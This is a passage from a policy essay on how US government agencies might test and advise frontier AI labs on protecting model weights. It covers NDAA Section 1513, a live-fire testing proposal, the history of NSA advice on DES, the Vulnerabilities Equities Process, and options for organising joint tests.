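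Section 1513 has more force because it works through contracts. The Pentagon must write a security framework and make its AI suppliers follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the strictest tier to provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's name for its most sensitive networks. The rules cover model weights, source code and training methods, but only for systems that the department acquires, so they might not cover a more capable model that a lab keeps for its own research. The Pentagon must also weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

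Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the June memo directs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. According to the White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memo offers partnerships to "willing" companies, so a lab could decline.

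The most complete proposal for government testing is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights. He wants the NSA, Cyber Command (the military's hacking force) and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire" exercises, using zero-days, break-ins, deception and insiders' passwords. The lab would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The government would also speed up security clearances, warn labs about particular threats and build a small, highly secure data centre for running models. A full-size one would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that companies won't pay for this because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind rivals that spent less.

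The proposal would test labs against much better attackers than they can hire. But private testers can already approximate the methods Nevo names. Cable taps, secret orders and broken encryption would have to come under "other techniques", and Nevo doesn't explain how the agencies would test them. None of the enacted measures in the table includes such exercises.

Congress may go further next year. The House committee's intelligence bill would write the AI Security Center's role into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). The 2027 defence bill was also unfinished in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the House had passed with a Senate committee's.

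The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Any of them could take up the testing of labs' defences, though none has that as its stated job. The force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to recommend how to oversee AI. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, has made incident reporting a priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that after the force's first meeting, Clayton called state espionage a reality for AI companies. He cited the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, but the article noted that he didn't say a state was behind it.

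### Sharing a secret without revealing it

An agency that knows about an attack can help a lab in four ways, each of which reveals less than the one before.

**Cleared staff.** The government can vet some of the lab's employees and tell them the details. These employees can then judge the evidence and design a repair, but they can't explain it to colleagues without clearances. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, called American clearance procedures too slow for the industry. American clearances are also normally for citizens only, and her impression from her contacts with labs is that they have many irreplaceable foreign engineers.

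Officials can warn a few people in a one-time classified briefing. In 2013, the FBI gave bank staff temporary clearances so that it could brief them on attacks against their websites. A briefing is quicker than full vetting, but attendees usually can't take notes away or test the claim on their own systems.

**Advice without reasons.** The agency tells the lab to replace a router or use longer keys without saying why. Anyone at the lab can act on the advice, but staff can't check whether it's right.

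**A verdict.** The agency examines a system and reports only that it passed or failed. A fail is valuable because it tells the lab to look for a problem. A pass is worth much less, since an agency that can break the system may prefer to hide the fact. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it can, and that it would admit this half the time. After a pass, the chance is still:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90) = 0.053, or about 5 percent

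If the agency would admit it only one time in ten, the chance stays at about 9 percent, and the lab has learned almost nothing from the verdict. These figures are invented, but the lab cannot find out the real ones.

### Good and bad advice on DES

The Data Encryption Standard shows why advice given without reasons is hard to judge. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency worked with IBM in the 1970s to strengthen the cipher's tables, but it also wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. People at IBM gave conflicting accounts of the work on the tables. One said the NSA had not dictated "a single wire" of the design, while another recalled that IBM sent the tables to Washington and got different ones back.

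The tables turned out to be unusually strong against differential cryptanalysis, the method that IBM and the NSA had kept secret, so whatever the NSA contributed to them seems to have been sound.

But shortening the key from 64 bits to 56 made it 256 times easier to find by trying every possibility, because each bit removed halves the work. The machine that in 1998 took four and a half days on average to find a 56-bit key would have needed about three years for a 64-bit key and 25 minutes for a 48-bit key, the length the NSA wanted.

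Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about half a day. Few organisations other than governments would have paid for one. Critics concluded that the NSA wanted a cipher that only it could break. Defenders point out that a Senate committee found in 1978 that IBM had agreed the key was long enough for commercial use, and nobody publicly broke DES for another two decades.

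Both pieces of advice suited an agency that wanted to protect American data from rivals without losing its own access. A lab that can't see an adviser's motives can still check whether the advice adds or removes protection. Adding a second layer of encryption does little harm if the unexplained warning is wrong. A lab should ask for public reasons before it shortens a key, drops half of a hybrid key exchange or relies on one recommended random number generator. Advice to replace a product falls in between, because the agency might have influence over the replacement. The lab can reduce that risk by choosing the new product itself.

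### When the tester also exploits flaws

A flaw in a widely used product is both a danger to the country's companies and a way for its spies to get into foreign networks. The American government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw not yet publicly known reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
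2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with an interest say whether they want to disclose the flaw or keep it.
3. If they disagree, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies decides, and an agency that objects can appeal to the White House.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

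The outcomes have varied. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a Windows flaw, for more than five years before it warned Microsoft about the flaw in 2017, after thieves had stolen the tool. The thieves published it, and the WannaCry attackers used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organizations. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA reported a flaw that would have let attackers forge certificates that Windows accepted.

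Critics object to the NSA's role as secretariat. Two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed in 2016 that the Department of Homeland Security take over that role and that the president formalize the process by executive order. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have put the process into law, but Congress didn't pass it. Agencies can keep some flaws out of the process if they have promised a seller or a foreign partner not to disclose them. The government has published few statistics about the process. It said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but didn't say how many it had withheld.

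Officials answer that spies need some flaws to do their job, and that foreign hackers may never find the same ones. The evidence on the second point is mixed. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 6 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws each year, while a Harvard team put the figure at 15 to 20 percent for the products it studied. Both estimates date from before AI models could find serious flaws in hours, so keeping a flaw secret is probably riskier now.

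The process also leaves out most of the attacks on labs that only states can carry out. The NSA could follow every rule without disclosing a cable tap, which isn't a product flaw, or a backdoor that an agency planted itself, which isn't a new discovery.

The head of the Super Intelligence Force has the same conflict. AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reported that Clayton leads it while serving as Director of National Intelligence, who helps issue Section 702 directives to American companies. His agencies have a strong interest in keeping Chinese spies out of American labs, so they may well give honest help. But a lab that shows them its network diagrams and key stores is also giving useful information to a government that can order the lab's providers to cooperate. Meserole asked Congress to clarify a different issue, which is when the public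 could obtain sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies.

### Why foreign customers may not accept the verdict

A German hospital or an Indian ministry may want to know whether American agencies can read what it sends to an AI lab. An NSA certificate can't settle that, because the NSA is one of the agencies that might be reading the data. This year's order cutting foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models gave such customers another reason to doubt that the US government would put their interests first.

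Allies have the same difficulty with each other. About 30 countries, including the United States and many of its allies, have agreed to recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls. Since 2014, that recognition has generally covered only fairly basic checks. If a product needs a more demanding evaluation, a government can insist on its own.

A verdict from two agencies that don't share their secrets would be more persuasive. A joint verdict from the NSA and GCHQ would add little, because they worked so closely together on MUSCULAR.

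### Three ways to organise the tests

| Arrangement | What the testers can see | What they can publish | What readers can trust it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency tests the lab | Secret methods, intelligence on foreign spies and whatever the lab shows them | Often only a verdict | Problems it reports; a clean result is weaker, especially for foreign readers |
| A private firm with cleared staff | The lab's systems, and the secrets an agency chooses to share | Most of the findings, after officials remove classified details | What the firm tried itself |
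| A joint team | The lab's systems, starting from positions that an agency helped choose | The starting positions, the methods used from there and the results | How the defences hold up from those positions |

Britain already uses private firms to test its own systems under the NCSC's CHECK scheme, which requires testers to have a security clearance. A similar scheme for AI labs could start with the same firms. But clearance only makes a tester eligible to hear a secret, and an agency can still decide that a particular lab doesn't need to know it.

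A joint team of agency staff and private testers would suit most labs better, because the agency could help without admitting what it can do. The agency could pick ten starting positions for the tests, such as having readable traffic from one link or the keys to one encryption device. Some would reflect attacks it knows to be possible, and the others would be decoys. The private testers would start from each position without knowing which were real, then publish how far they got. A foreign customer could ask its own government to add positions to the list.

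The agency could still leave out the attack it most wants to keep for itself, so the lab should let it add tests but never remove any. The private testers should write the report for the same reason.
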